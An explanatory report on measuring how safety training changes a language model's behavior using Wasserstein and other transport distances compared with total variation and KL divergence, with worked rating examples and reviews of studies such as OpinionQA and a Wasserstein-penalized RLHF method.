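# Measuring how safety training changes a language model's behavior with optimal transport distances

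## What is compared, and how a transport distance is defined

Optimal transport distances measure how far apart two probability distributions are by the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. The best known is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. Researchers use these distances, and several alternatives, to measure how much a language model changes with further training. This report covers changes from safety training, which is fine-tuning that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

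No published study appears to use a transport distance over text embeddings (vectors of numbers that represent texts) to compare the same model immediately before and after safety training. Most of the evidence comes from related research on tuning on human feedback, fine-tuning that weakened a model's safety, and evaluating machine-generated text.

### The model and its training

Given a prompt, a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and the user receives one response sampled from it. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one draw and a full answer on the next. Because a single pair of responses may differ by chance, a fair comparison of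 two models has to compare their distributions.

Safety training usually starts with supervised examples and continues with reinforcement learning or another method that learns from preferences between responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. In the supervised stage, a model drafts a response to a risky prompt with the written safety policy in view, and a second model discards unsafe drafts. The first model then learns to produce the remaining responses from the prompt alone. In the reinforcement learning stage, each response gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1. The reward is their product, so a clearly unsafe response gets no reward, however useful it is. OpenAI's earlier method taught the model either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent.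 The newer method also rewards partial answers that leave out the dangerous detail. The two methods probably change the distribution of responses differently, since refusals tend to be short and similar, while partial answers tend to be long and varied.

### Output, behavior and representation distributions

The most complete object to compare is the output distribution, the probabilities that a model gives to its possible responses to a prompt. *ThinkSafe* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method for reasoning models, uses this distribution directly. Its analysis measures possible training targets against a frozen copy of the model's distribution from before safety fine-tuning. Nobody can list every possible response, so practical comparisons often look at one token at a time. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) did this with Qwen3-0.6B,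 a small open-weight model, and two safety-trained versions of it. At each position in 500 responses that the original model had written to harmful prompts, the experiment compared the next-token probabilities of each version with those of a "teacher", which was the original model with extra safety context in its prompt. The teacher and the version being compared with it received the same preceding response text, so earlier differences in wording could not accumulate.

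A behavior distribution is the distribution of some score, such as toxicity, over a model's responses to a set of prompts. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. The model samples a response to each prompt, a scoring function assigns each prompt and response a number between 0 and 1, and the behavior distribution is the resulting distribution of scores. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned three safety-tuned models (from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families) to remove safety, produced ten corrupted checkpoints of each, and compared toxicity scores before and after. Scores take little computation to compare because they lie on a line. But the comparison misses everything the score ignores, as well as changes that cancel across prompts. For example, a model that becomes safer on weapons questions and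 more harmful on medical ones can keep the same pooled distribution of scores.

The third candidate is the representation distribution, which is the distribution of a model's activation vectors over a set of prompts. Each layer of the network produces such a vector, usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long, as the model processes a prompt. Measuring this distribution requires access to the network's internals, whereas measuring a behavior distribution requires only sending prompts and reading the responses. Training can change the vectors with little visible effect on the responses, so the representation distance can be large when the behavior distance is small.

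Each of these comparisons also needs a reference set, which consists of the prompts given to both models and the distribution the trained model is compared with. Changing the reference set changes the distance, even when both models stay the same.

### Moving probability from one place to another

All the definitions use one small invented example. An evaluator gives a model a set of harmful prompts before and after safety training, and rates each response from 1 (safe) to 4 (fully harmful). The shares of responses rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 before training, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05 after. Each set of four shares is a behavior distribution.

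Gaspard Monge posed the transport problem in 1781 as moving a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. Peyré and Cuturi (2018), in *Computational Optimal Transport*, retell it with warehouses that hold a raw material and factories that need it. A transport company charges a known price, called the ground cost, for moving one unit from a given warehouse to a given factory. In the rating example, the natural ground cost is the number of steps between two ratings, so moving probability from 4 to 1 has three times the ground cost of moving it from 2 to 1.

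A coupling, or transport plan, pairs the probability mass of one distribution with that of the other. For the ratings, it is a four-by-four table. The entry in row 4, column 1 is the amount of probability that moves from rating 4 to rating 1. Each row must add up to its rating's share before training, and each column to its rating's share afterwards. The cost of the plan is the sum of all the entries, each multiplied by its ground cost.

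Monge required all the sand at one spot to go to the same destination. That rule would make the rating example impossible, because the starting shares are all 0.2 or 0.4, and no combination of them adds up to a share of 0.05. In 1942 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed plans to split the mass at a single point among several destinations. With that change, at least one valid plan always exists, and for finite distributions, finding an optimal plan is a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem.

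The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024), in *Statistical Optimal Transport*, define a family of such distances, of which two are common:

- W1 takes distance as the ground cost, and equals the smallest average distance that any coupling achieves.
- W2 takes squared distance as the ground cost, finds the smallest average, and then takes the square root.

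One plan for the example leaves as much probability in place as possible. It moves 0.15 from rating 3 to rating 1, which adds 0.30 steps, and 0.35 from rating 4 to rating 1, which adds 1.05, for a total of 1.35 steps. Another plan matches responses in order of harm, pairing the most harmful before training with the most harmful afterwards and continuing down the ranking. It moves more probability over shorter distances, and its total is also 1.35. Pairing the two distributions at random gives a higher total of 1.61.

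The first two plans tie under W1 but not under W2. When distances are squared, the plan that leaves most mass in place totals 3.75 and the order-preserving plan totals 2.75, which is the minimum, so W2 is the square root of 2.75, about 1.66 steps. Squaring gives a few long moves more weight than many short ones covering the same total distance. That might suit an evaluator who cares most about rare, drastic changes, but it could also let a handful of odd responses dominate the result.

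A plan of this kind describes how to turn one set of shares into another with the least total movement. It does not track individual responses, since a response sampled before training has no particular successor afterwards. The statement "0.35 moved from rating 4 to rating 1" therefore describes a change in shares, not in particular responses. The tie above shows that more than one plan can give the same minimum distance.

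W1 and W2 are true distances. They are zero only when the two distributions are identical, they are the same in both directions, and they satisfy the triangle inequality. If a model goes through supervised training and then reinforcement learning, the total shift therefore cannot exceed the sum of the shifts at the two stages. It can be smaller if the later stage undoes part of the earlier one.

### The formula on a line

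When outcomes lie on a line, nobody needs to search over plans. Take the cumulative distribution function of each distribution, meaning the share of responses at or below each value. W1 is the area between the two curves. On a scale with equal steps, that area is a sum of gaps:

| Rating | Share before | Share after | At or below, before | At or below, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
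| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.35. Each gap is the probability that has to cross the boundary between one rating and the next, so their sum equals the cost of the best plan. The largest possible W1 on this scale is 3, for a model that goes from always fully harmful to always safe (or the reverse), so 1.35 is 45% of the maximum.

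Researchers already use this calculation to compare models with human survey answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a ten-point answer scale, so there are nine gaps to add. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) divides the result by the number of options minus one, just as dividing 1.35 by 3 gives 0.45. Both papers are about opinions and knowledge, not safety training.

Real safety evaluations produce data in the same form. Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade the harm of responses on four levels: negligible, low, moderate and high. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of the unsafe responses from GPT-5 Thinking were moderate or high in harm, compared with 42.7% for the older o3. W1 adds the gaps at the three boundaries between levels, and the gap at the boundary between low and moderate is 28 percentage points, so W1 between the two harm distributions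 is at least 0.28 steps. The comparison covers only responses already labeled unsafe. It also compares two finished models with different architectures and training data, so it cannot isolate the effect of safety training on a single model.

Measuring distance with the ratings 1 to 4 assumes that all steps are equally long. If the evaluator decides that the step from 3 to 4 is twice as serious as the others, the last gap counts double, and W1 rises from 1.35 to 1.70 with no change in the data. Distances between whole texts are harder to define because there is no obvious number of steps between two paragraphs. Researchers generally pass each text through an encoder, a fixed model that turns it into a vector, and use the distance between vectors as the ground cost. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compared human-written and machine-generated biographies this way, using squared distance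 between embeddings and an entropy-regularized form of W2 that is faster to compute. Because the encoder is separate from the model under study, these vectors describe the model's outputs, not its representation distribution.

### The same distance as a difference in average scores

W1 has a second definition, the Kantorovich dual, which doesn't involve transport. It uses functions that give each outcome a score and have a slope of at most 1, meaning that the scores of any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between them. W1 is the largest difference between the average scores under the two distributions that any such function can produce.

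In the example, the rating is a permitted score, and its average falls from 2.8 before training to 1.45 after, a difference of 1.35. This also proves that no transport plan has a smaller average distance. Any coupling gives an upper bound on W1 and any permitted score gives a lower bound, so when the bounds are equal, the coupling and the score are both optimal (*Functional Analysis*, 2021).

The dual implies that if W1 between two sets of responses is 0.1, the average of any score with slope at most 1 differs by at most 0.1 between them. This holds even for scores nobody has thought to compute. The guarantee is weak for scores that change sharply between responses the encoder places close together. For example, if two recipes differ by a single digit and have nearly the same encoding, a classifier that labels one "safe" and the other "unsafe" has a very steep slope there, and its average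 can change a lot while W1 barely changes.

Other distances are defined the same way but with a different family of functions. The neural net distance in the audit by Richter and colleagues takes the score from a restricted class of neural networks, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from average pairwise similarities, uses another class of functions.

### Total variation and KL divergence

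Total variation is the transport distance when the ground cost is 0 for staying in place and 1 for any move. The minimum total cost is then the amount of probability that has to move. Chewi and colleagues list several equivalent forms, of which the easiest to compute is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the example, that is (0.5 + 0 + 0.15 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.5. Total variation is also the largest difference in the probability of any event. Here, the share of responses with rating 1 rose by 0.5, and no other group of ratings shifted by more. Peyré and Cuturi leave out the factor of one half, which would make the figure 1.0.

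KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome, averaged under the first. For the trained model relative to the original:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.4) ≈ 0.70

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Almost all of the total comes from the first term, because rating 1 became 3.5 times as likely and has a weight of 0.7 in the average. The near disappearance of fully harmful responses gets a weight of only 0.05. Averaging under the original model instead reverses the emphasis and gives about 0.86 nats. Because the two directions give different values, KL is not a distance in the strict sense, and anyone who reports it has to state the direction. It is infinite if the first distribution gives any probability to an outcome that the second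 rules out.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the model's KL divergence from a starting model, often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026; *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). That divergence is between distributions over whole responses, while the 0.70 nats above is between distributions over four ratings. Because sorting responses into ratings discards information, the divergence between the response distributions is at least 0.70 nats and probably far larger.

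### What the numbers tell

Two variations on the example show where the measures differ. In the first, the model starts from the same shares, but after training 70% of the responses have rating 3, one step short of fully harmful. The second mirrors the original example, so the model becomes more harmful.

| Case | Before | After | Change in average rating | W1 | Total variation | KL, after from before |
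|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.05 | −1.35 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Gathered at rating 3 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.05, 0.7, 0.05 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Mirror image | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.2, 0.7 | +1.35 | 1.35 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Total variation and KL have the same values in the first two cases, where one model became mostly safe and the other mostly rather harmful, because both measures compare probabilities outcome by outcome and do not use the order of the ratings. W1 uses that order, which the evaluator supplied through the ground cost, and is 1.35 for the mostly safe model and 0.50 for the other. W1 is still bounded by the total variation. Each unit of probability that moves on this scale travels between one and three steps, so W1 must lie between one and three times the total variation, here between 0.5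 and 1.5. Two evaluators who use different measures will often agree that a shift is large but disagree about which of two shifts is larger.

In the mirror-image case, none of the three distances shows that the model got worse, because a distance has no sign. Only the change in the average rating shows this. W1 equals the size of that change here because all the movement was in one direction. When some responses get safer and others more harmful, W1 is larger than the change in the average, as in the middle row.

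Some researchers prefer transport distances because the ground cost accounts for how different the new responses are from the old ones. Others prefer likelihood divergences such as KL because they use the model's own probabilities, need no encoder, and match the quantity that training already controls. A third group prefers statistical tests, which check, at a known false alarm rate, whether a difference is larger than sampling alone would produce. They argue that an auditor needs to know this first.

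Researchers disagree about practical choices, such as which prompts to run, what to compare the trained model against, and how to estimate a distance from a limited sample of high-dimensional vectors. Shortcuts for that estimate, such as sliced distances and a formula for Gaussian distributions, each have drawbacks. Researchers also disagree about which encoder to trust and whether to look inside the model at all. The hardest question is whether a larger shift means a safer model. It doesn't always, because a model could shift just as far toward unsafe behavior.

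## Why some researchers prefer transport distances

Some researchers prefer transport distances mainly because they take account of how far probability moves, as W1 did in the ratings example. These researchers also point out that the distance stays finite when two distributions have no outcomes in common, and that calculating it produces a plan pairing old outcomes with new ones.

### Distributions that do not overlap

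*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) gives the simplest case. If one distribution puts all its probability at 0 and the other puts all of it at 10, W1 is 10. If the second puts all of it at 1 instead, W1 is 1. In both cases, KL divergence is infinite, total variation is 1, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, is at its maximum, log 2.

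*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) used a similar example to argue for W1 in training image generators. Two distributions are spread evenly along parallel line segments, and the task is to slide one onto the other. W1 equals the gap between the lines, so it shrinks steadily as they approach. *GAIT* (2019) calculates that KL stays infinite and Jensen-Shannon stays at log 2 until the lines coincide. Neither can guide a training algorithm toward the target.

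Language models usually give every token some probability, however small, so the KL divergence between two full output distributions is usually finite. But evaluators usually work with samples, and two sets of long responses rarely contain the same text. If each distinct text counts as its own outcome, the total variation between the sets is 1 whether training changed the model slightly or completely.

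Access to the probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, consider a developer who has human ratings for an old model's responses and wants to estimate a new model's quality. A standard method weights each rated response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. That ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences compound. If the new model gives each token 95% of its old probability, the ratio for a 200-token response is about 0.00004, and the rating hardly counts. In a simulation with one-dimensional data, the ratios collapsed toward zero when the two distributions were far apart, and methods that relied on them had large errors.

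Xiang and colleagues instead embed each prompt and response as a vector and choose weights for the old responses that bring them as close as possible to the new ones in Wasserstein distance. Because the weights can be chosen freely, the optimal plan matches each new response to the nearest old one. This method had the lowest error in the simulation, and it doesn't require probabilities, which many companies don't release. However, it matches every new response to an old one, even when nothing in the old set resembles it, so a finite distance doesn't guarantee a meaningful match.

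The transport plan can also be useful. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses one to find which parts of a response changed after a slight change to the prompt. It splits both responses into segments, sets the ground cost to one minus the cosine similarity of the segments' embeddings, and finds the plan with the lowest total cost. The cost of moving each original segment is its "drift". An evaluator could do the same with responses from before and after safety training, and might find that most of the cost comes from pairing detailed instructions with refusals. KL can also be split into one term per outcome, but those terms only show which outcomes gained or lost probability and don't pair an outcome with its nearest replacement.

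### OpinionQA

The best-known application of W1 to language models is in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which studies political and social opinions. The researchers built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran in the United States between 2017 and 2021. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with answers from 60 demographic groups. The researchers put the questions to nine now-outdated models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters.

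For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. They compared this distribution with the human one using W1, because most of the answers have an order. Suppose every person answers "A great deal", one model always answers "A fair amount", and another always answers "Not at all". With the answers numbered from 1 to 4, W1 is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, while KL and total variation are the same for both models.

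Their alignment score turns this distance into a similarity:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W1 / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answers, not counting refusal, and N − 1 is the largest possible W1. A score of 1 means the distributions match on every question, and 0 means that they sit at opposite ends of every scale. These are some of the scores by political group:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
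|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |

The first two models are OpenAI's and the others are AI21's. "Tuned" means that the developer trained the model further on instructions or human feedback. OpenAI's tuned model scored lower with all three groups, and its closest group shifted from moderates to liberals. Each of the 60 human groups was closer to the overall population than any of the nine models was.

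W1 depends on the model's certainty as well as its opinion, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model's typical opinion moved away from the group's. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people disagree with one another. Suppose 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people choose the four answers. A model that always gives the most popular answer and a model that picks answers at random both have a W1 of 0.75, and so an alignment of 0.75.

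OpinionQA is often relevant to discussions of how tuning changes a model, but it wasn't designed for before-and-after comparisons. OpenAI's two models are not a clean pair, because the company developed text-davinci-003 from text-davinci-002, which it had built on code-davinci-002, not davinci. AI21's models are closer to a true pair, since j1-grande-v2-beta is a tuned version of j1-grande. Between them, the score for moderates fell only from 0.810 to 0.804. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the researchers suspected that j1-grande might already have had some instruction tuning.

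The scores also measure each model's distance from people, not the distance between the two models. The triangle inequality bounds that distance only loosely. For moderates, davinci's average distance is 0.208 of the scale and text-davinci-003's is 0.295, so the average distance between the two models must be between 0.087 and 0.503.

The most serious limit for safety research is that the distance leaves out refusals. Santurkar and colleagues excluded them because a refusal has no natural place between "A great deal" and "Not at all". They reported refusal rates separately: 13.7% for davinci, 2.0% for text-davinci-003 and 1.5% for people. Here the tuned model refused less, probably because multiple-choice questions encourage picking an option. But safety training changes refusals most, so a distance that excludes them could miss the training's main effect.

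It is also unclear whether the models' answers reflect opinions at all. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that the models strongly favored certain answer letters, such as "A". When they averaged over different answer orders, the base models' answers became almost uniform, and models seemed most aligned with whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. The same pattern appeared when they used the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA and its alignment measure. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that the rankings of models and groups mostly held when the answers were shuffled, but they used a single shuffle per question instead of averaging over many.

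The effect can be large compared with the differences between models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the order of survey answers for models imitating demographic groups, and the average answer shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. W1 is never smaller than the difference in averages, so the W1 distance between the two orderings was at least that much. This is more than twice the 0.087 gap between OpenAI's two models, although the experiments used different models and questions. Switching to a different distance would not solve this problem. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found the bias when they used KL for the census questions, whose answers mostly have no order.

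### Before and after a fine-tuning intervention

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* comes closer to a before-and-after design, because it tests the same models before and after a training run. Its only test question, from the World Values Survey, is how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had each model answer as 63 different personas, such as a Chinese woman over 65 with a medium level of education. They collected 100 answers per persona and computed W1 between those answers and the answers of real people with the same profile, then divided it by 9 so that the maximum is 1.

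They then fine-tuned two models, each on the five personas for which it had done worst. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. The training data came from other survey questions and excluded religion. The average distance fell by 16.8% for Bielik-11B, a Polish model whose five personas were all American, but rose by 13.9% for Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model whose five personas were all Chinese.

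The personas outside the training set are more revealing:

| Model and personas | Average change in distance | Closer | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, Chinese | +50.2% | 3 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Bielik, Slovak | −10.4% | 20 of 23 | 3 of 23 |
| Qwen, Chinese (not trained on) | +27.6% | 2 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Qwen, American | −13.5% | 15 of 17 | 1 of 17 |

Bielik's average change over the 58 personas outside its training set was small and not statistically significant, because gains for some groups offset losses for others. The researchers attribute this to training having made Bielik's answers more religious for everyone. This improved the match for Slovaks, whose real average is 6.4, but not for Chinese respondents, whose average is 2.8. Changes in safety can cancel out across prompts in the same way.

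A distance has no sign, so the researchers had to look at the cumulative curves to see that Qwen's answers for an elderly Chinese persona had moved further up the scale, away from the human answers. The study also measures how far a model's answers are from people's answers, not how far apart two versions of a model are. It covers only one question, one prompt format and training for cultural fit, and the models refused none of the 31,500 queries. It therefore shows that W1 can detect the effects of fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence about safety training.

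### Entropy-regularized transport

These studies use scales with at most ten answers, where the formula for points on a line gives W1 directly. A language model's next token may have hundreds of thousands of possible values, which do not lie on a line. Finding the optimal plan then requires solving a linear program, and *Optimal transport problems regularized by generic convex functions* (2020) gives the running time as roughly the cube of the number of outcomes. That is far too slow to repeat for every token of a training run.

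In 2013 the mathematician Marco Cuturi proposed solving a slightly different problem. Entropy-regularized transport minimizes

total transport cost − (1/λ) × entropy of the plan

The entropy is higher when the plan spreads probability over more pairs of outcomes, so the extra term favors spread-out plans. A larger λ makes it weaker, and the result approaches the ordinary transport cost as λ grows. The extra term guarantees a single best plan, which has a simple form. If C is the ground cost between outcomes i and j, the amount paired between them is

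P(i, j) = u(i) × K(i, j) × v(j), where K(i, j) = exp(−λ C(i, j))

The problem is now to find one number u for each row of the plan and one number v for each column. The Sinkhorn iteration does this in a few steps:

1. Compute K from the ground costs. Pairs of similar outcomes get values near 1, and distant pairs get values near 0.
2. Set every u and v to 1.
3. For each row, set u(i) to the trained model's probability for outcome i, divided by the sum of K(i, j) × v(j) over all j. Each row of the plan now has the right total.
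4. For each column, set v(j) to the reference model's probability for outcome j, divided by the sum of K(i, j) × u(i) over all i. The columns now have the right totals, but the rows are slightly off again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers barely change.

For example, suppose the only tokens are "cat" and "kitten", one unit apart. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model 0.3 and 0.7. Ordinary W1 is 0.5, since half the probability has to move one unit. Take λ = 2.3, so that K is 1 for staying in place and 0.1 for moving. After the first round, the "cat" row adds up to 0.66 instead of the trained model's 0.30. The next three rounds bring it to 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30.

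The final plan pairs 0.501 of the reference model's "cat" with the trained model's "kitten", and 0.001 of the reference model's "kitten" with the trained model's "cat". Exact transport would not include the second move, which raises the transport cost from 0.500 to 0.502. It appears because the entropy term favors spreading probability over more pairs, and a smaller λ would increase this spreading. As a result, the regularized value is generally not zero even for two identical distributions. A variant called the Sinkhorn divergence corrects this bias.

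Each round takes time proportional to the square of the number of outcomes, so 1,000 outcomes require on the order of a million operations per round, compared with a billion for the linear program. A large λ can make values of K so small that a computer may round them to zero. At λ = 100, for example, K for a move of one unit is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes a version that avoids this problem by working with logarithms.

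### Using a transport distance in training

In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Na, Na and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback with a Wasserstein distance. In their motivating example, a model is shown a picture of a small cat and chooses its next word from "cat", "kitten", "dog" and "table". The reference model strongly favors "cat", while one trained model favors "kitten" and another favors "table". KL is infinite for both trained models, and Jensen-Shannon gives both the same value. The Wasserstein distance is smaller for the model that favors "kitten", as most people would expect.

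The researchers define the ground cost between two tokens as the Euclidean distance between their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the reference model's input. They keep the matrix of these costs fixed during training. At each position in a response, they run the Sinkhorn iteration on the two models' next-token distributions.

Reinforcement learning needs a penalty for each token the model samples, and the iteration supplies one in the token's dual variable, φ = (1/λ) log u. When the trained model shifts probability from one token to another, the regularized distance grows at a rate equal to the second token's penalty minus the first's. In the two-token example, the penalty for "kitten" is about 1.22 higher than for "cat", so training discourages the model from moving further toward "kitten". Na and colleagues print this formula with a minus sign, which would reward such moves,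 but their own derivation gives a plus sign, as do the standard updates in *Amortized Optimal Transport from Sliced Potentials* (2026).

The resulting penalty is similar to the KL penalty. The KL penalty for a token is the log of its probability under the trained model minus the log of its probability under the reference model. From step 3, λφ has the same first term but subtracts the log of a weighted sum over the token and its neighbors. Roughly, the method compares the trained model's probability for "kitten" with the support the reference model gives to "kitten" and similar words together. In one training run, the two penalties had a correlation of 0.917.

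To make the method fast enough, the researchers use two approximations. They keep distances only for each token's 512 nearest neighbors and treat all other tokens as infinitely far away. They also keep only the 128 most likely tokens from each model, plus the sampled one, and lump the remaining probability together. Each training step then takes just 2.5% longer than with KL. But the first approximation weakens part of the original argument for transport distances. If "table" is not among the 512 nearest neighbors of "cat", the method treats them as infinitely far apart, so it loses the advantage of a finite distance for exactly the large changes in the example.

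The researchers trained models with each penalty and asked GPT-4o which of two responses was better, using 50 prompts at a time and repeating the comparison five times. These are the shares of comparisons that the Wasserstein version won against the KL version:

| Model | Task | Win rate against KL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Summarizing Reddit posts | 0.608 |
| Gemma-2B | Dialogue | 0.616 |
| Gemma-7B | Summarizing Reddit posts | 0.532 |
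| Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat | Dialogue | 0.560 |

The results for Gemma-2B are fairly convincing. The larger Gemma model's win rate of 0.532 is about 133 wins in 250 comparisons, which could easily happen by chance. The dialogue data covers harmlessness as well as helpfulness, but GPT-4o judged only helpfulness, so none of these results shows that the method makes models safer.

They also don't show that the distance is a good measurement. A penalty can improve training for other reasons, such as being more lenient, and the researchers found that theirs generally was. On the summarizing task, they normally stopped the Sinkhorn iteration after 10 rounds. Running 30 rounds should measure the distance more accurately, but the win rate against KL fell from 0.608 to 0.536, so a higher win rate doesn't imply a more accurate measurement.

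A more relevant check compares the penalties with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning by matching the vectors of their words. A good measure of change should be lower when the original and trained models' responses are more similar. For summaries, the correlation in the expected direction was 0.22 for the Wasserstein penalty and 0.17 for KL. For dialogue, it was 0.17 for Wasserstein and 0.02 for KL. The Wasserstein penalty had the stronger correlation in both cases, but all four correlations are weak. BERTScore also relies on embeddings, so it may depend on some of the same assumptions as the Wasserstein penalty about which words are alike.

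### The ground cost as a human choice

The main objection to transport distances is that the result depends on the ground cost, which somebody has to choose. Santurkar and colleagues assumed that all steps between survey answers are equal, and placed answers like "Neither" at the middle of the scale. Na and colleagues relied on a model's token embeddings. Other researchers could reasonably choose differently and get a different distance from the same data. An evaluator with an interest in the result could also try several ground costs and report only the most favorable distance.

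Supporters of transport distances reply that using KL involves a choice too. KL depends only on the outcomes' probabilities, not their meanings, so its value stays the same if "kitten" and "table" swap places in the vocabulary. In effect, it treats all distinct outcomes as equally different. This is a strange assumption for text, where "I can't help with that" and "I cannot help with that" are distinct outcomes with the same meaning. A transport distance at least requires the evaluator to state an assumption about how much outcomes differ, which others can examine and dispute.

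This reply is persuasive, but it doesn't justify any particular ground cost. KL has the practical advantage that its assumption is the same for everyone, so two laboratories with the same probabilities will get the same number. With a transport distance, the choice of ground cost can determine whether the most important change counts at all. In OpinionQA, the average probability of refusing differed by 11.7 percentage points between davinci and text-davinci-003. If a refusal is as far from every answer as the two ends of the scale are from each other, that difference alone puts the models at least 0.117 apart. If it is half as far, the minimum is about 0.06. If refusals are left out, as they were in OpinionQA, they add nothing. Publishing the cost matrix and results for a few alternatives lets readers judge how much the measured distance depends on the ground cost.

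## Why others prefer likelihood divergences

KL divergence requires only the token probabilities of the two models, with no encoder or ground cost. It also splits exactly into one term per token, which shows where in a response the models differ. Many training methods already penalize it.

### Adding up over tokens

Write p for the trained model's distribution over responses to a prompt and q for the original model's. Each model's probability for a response is a product over its tokens, so the log of the ratio is a sum:

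ln [p(response) / q(response)] = sum over positions t of ln [p(token t | earlier tokens) / q(token t | earlier tokens)]

Averaging both sides over responses from the trained model gives the chain rule:

KL(p‖q) = sum over t of the average, over earlier tokens drawn from p, of KL(p's next-token distribution ‖ q's next-token distribution)

Suppose the trained model opens with a refusal 95% of the time and the original 20% of the time, and both otherwise start to comply. The first position contributes 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.2) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.8), or about 1.34 nats. If the next-token distributions then differ by 0.1 nats after a refusal and by 2 nats after a compliant opening, the second position adds 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2, or about 0.2 nats. The 2-nat difference adds only 0.1 nats to the total because the trained model rarely starts to comply.

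Researchers can't sum over all possible responses, so they estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence by sampling responses from the trained model, scoring them under both the trained and original models, and averaging the log ratios. A single response can give a negative value, although the true divergence is never negative. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces this noise by replacing each sampled token's log ratio with the divergence between the two full next-token distributions. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) recommends the same change because the usual estimate uses only the sampled token's probability from each distribution.

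### The quantity that training penalizes

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) calls KL regularization "ubiquitous" in reinforcement learning for language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the reward usually comes at the end of a response, while the KL penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, applies at every token.

Multiplying the original probability of each response by exp(reward/β) and rescaling gives the best model under this objective. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as training that "tilts the reference policy toward high-reward responses". Suppose the reward is 1 for safe responses and 0 for harmful ones, and the original model responds safely 20% of the time. With β = 0.5, the best model is safe 65% of the time, at a KL of 0.47 nats. With β = 0.25, it is safe 93% of the time, at 1.27 nats. A developer can therefore read KL as how far the model has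 to diverge from the original for a given gain in reward.

Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a KL divergence, but a different one. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023) expresses it as the divergence of a target distribution of good responses from the model, so the average is over the target's responses rather than the model's. This objective doesn't keep the model near its starting point, and some reinforcement learning methods also omit the KL penalty that would. Developers who use the penalty apply it to training prompts, and the divergence may be very different on an auditor's prompts.

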